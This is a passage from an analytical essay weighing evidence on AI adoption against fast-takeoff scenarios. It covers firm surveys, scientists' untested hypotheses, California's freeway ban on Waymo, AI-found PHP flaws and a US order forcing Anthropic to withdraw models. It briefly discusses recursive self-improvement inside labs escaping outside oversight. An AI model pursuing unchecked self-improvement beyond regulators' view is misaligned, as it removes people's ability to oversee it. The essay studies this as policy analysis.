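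Genre and Parpais (2026) analysed a survey of some 7,000 firms in France with at least 20 employees. About two thirds used generative AI, mainly in support functions, and 31 per cent of those, or about one firm in five overall, had already seen productivity gains. The firms expected larger gains within three years, along with a moderate loss of jobs. Genre and Parpais conclude that adoption is no longer the main difficulty, and that firms now have to turn it into lasting improvements in how they are organised.

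Three months after that survey, the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) still described adoption by firms as modest. Both can be accurate, because the survey's two thirds includes firms that were only experimenting.

Widespread use of AI can change little if it speeds up only a small part of a process. Suppose a welfare claim takes ten days, with one day of writing and nine days of waiting for documents and approvals. If AI halves the writing time, the claimant gets an answer after nine and a half days. Saving a week would mean changing who approves claims, which documents they need, and perhaps the law. A chatbot can suggest those changes on the first day, but the department still has to agree to them, train people and find out what goes wrong.

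Unofficial use also matters for institutional risk because audits can miss it. Narayanan and Kapoor want auditors to test systems before they go live, but when an official quietly asks a chatbot whether to believe a claimant, the organisation has deployed no system to test. AI could therefore influence many decisions in an organisation that has officially barely adopted it.

### Untested ideas and closed freeways

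Scientific research is a good example of what happens when AI speeds up only part of a job. In September 2026, Codreanu and colleagues published *AI in Science*, a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. *AI in Science* concludes that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

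Someone who used to need 40 hours for a week's work and now needs 33 can do about 21 per cent more. That is a large gain for any ordinary technology, but Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast with AI, and she thinks it took that much to double the company's pace of progress. The scientists' figure may also be too high, because they estimated their own savings, and the programmers in METR's first trial were wrong when they did the same.

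A longer list of untested ideas is some of the more direct evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that slower physical work still limits progress when thinking gets faster, though it could simply mean that AI produces many bad ideas. The evidence applies less to AI research and mathematics, where a computer can do much of the testing.

Self-driving cars show a different limit on adoption. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, there were no injuries or collisions. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

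Waymo's cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, but the state still restricted them. A regulator who sees a strange mistake near a police cordon has reason to wonder what the same software would do in other untested situations, and can't work that out from a good average. This is the kind of safety limit that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and here it applied to a company that had worked on its technology for two decades.

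However, the ban slowed only one part of Waymo's expansion, and the company was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The case doesn't prove that regulators can hold back AI in general, because a car needs permission to use a public road, while a company can run a model on its own computers without anyone's permission.

### Emergency patches and an emergency order

Gradual diffusion is reassuring only if institutions can also cope when something happens suddenly. Two events in 2026 tested this.

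The programming language PHP runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that on 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

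Five days later, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but no mass exploitation. The lack of mass exploitation is encouraging for people who favour resilience. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay had recommended rewarding experts who find flaws, with or without AI, and using AI to test systems before attackers do. Here, researchers using AI found the flaws before attackers did, and nobody had to restrict the models.

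The episode was also a near miss. So many websites shared the same software that one leak put most of the web at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor warn of the same weakness when everyone depends on a few AI models. The BBC has staff who can shut part of a site within hours, while a small clinic may not hear about the problem for weeks. Installing a patch is also much easier than replacing a hospital's old equipment. The case is therefore decent evidence that well-run organisations can respond in days, but weak evidence about the schools, hospitals and small agencies that the essay describes as most exposed.

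The other event is evidence of how fast a government can act against an AI company. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework giving officials early access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

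Kapoor and Narayanan look right about this kind of action. Only a month earlier, they had warned that presidents would find it tempting because it needs no legislation, and had cited the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as a worrying example of the control it already exercised.

The order is harder to reconcile with the idea that institutions are always too slow. Robodebt's averaging continued for nearly five years despite legal doubts, whereas Anthropic's models became unavailable almost at once. A government can act very quickly when it already has the legal power and only has to deal with one company, but writing good rules takes longer. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders could hardly judge whether officials were using their power well.

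The order was also poorly targeted as a response to recursive self-improvement, because taking a model away from customers doesn't by itself stop the company from using it for research. An official who wanted to slow that process would need to know what was happening inside the laboratory and have the power to restrict that too.

### What slow diffusion leaves open

Most of these observations favour gradual diffusion, but they are much weaker evidence against a fast takeoff than they seem. *AI 2027* describes AI improving itself inside a few companies while most of the economy carries on much as before, so one would expect ordinary employment figures early in that scenario too.

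Suppose somebody is undecided between gradual diffusion and a fast takeoff of this kind. They think today's modest economic effects had a 90 per cent chance of occurring if diffusion is gradual and a 70 per cent chance if a fast takeoff is coming. Seeing those effects should raise their confidence in the gradual view from 50 per cent to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56 per cent

which is hardly a reason to change jobs. The figures do more damage to Christiano's old expectation that weaker AI would transform the economy before AGI arrived. If that view, combined with a short timeline, gave today's figures only a 10 per cent chance, someone undecided between it and gradual diffusion should now be 90 per cent confident in the latter. These probabilities are invented, but slow adoption should generally count most against people who expected fast adoption.

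There is already some evidence that AI can improve quickly without equally rapid changes in the wider economy. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and American payroll data show that total employment kept growing during many of the same months. In July, Narayanan told an audience of AI researchers that their own community had been the first to face the question of how to adapt, both in software engineering and in AI research.

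However, AI companies still depend on customers and investors for the money to buy chips. If most organisations got little from AI, that money might run short, so slow diffusion could slow the loop. The shortage would have to come before the loop produced something valuable enough to cover the loop's costs.

Better data could also reveal more than today's totals. The Stanford researchers update their main results every month. If the gap spread from 22-year-olds to people with twenty years' experience, it would suggest that AI was acquiring the unwritten knowledge that has so far protected experienced workers, which would seriously weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. Researchers could also measure how long organisations take to redesign their work after each new AI ability appears. If that delay fell from ten years to two, past technologies would be a poor guide to how much time institutions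 have. If it stayed near ten while models improved enormously, even people who expect superintelligence soon should probably allow more time for it to change hospitals and factories.

Faster adoption would not clearly favour the capability-centred priority, though, because organisations that use AI more can also do more harm with it. If many welfare departments suddenly adopted AI, that would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, but it would also strengthen the case for hiring the auditors they want. Very slow adoption would support their forecast but reduce the need for those auditors.

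Perhaps because the figures are mixed, nobody prominent in these debates seems to have changed sides over them. The nearest case is Derek Thompson, who reconsidered AI's effect on jobs. When the first version of the Stanford study appeared, he wrote in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* that he was "thinking about changing my mind again" on whether AI was reducing work for young Americans. By May 2026 he accepted that the effect was slow, citing average GDP growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising pay and employment even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. He still considered AI dangerous because of cyberattacks and biological weapons.
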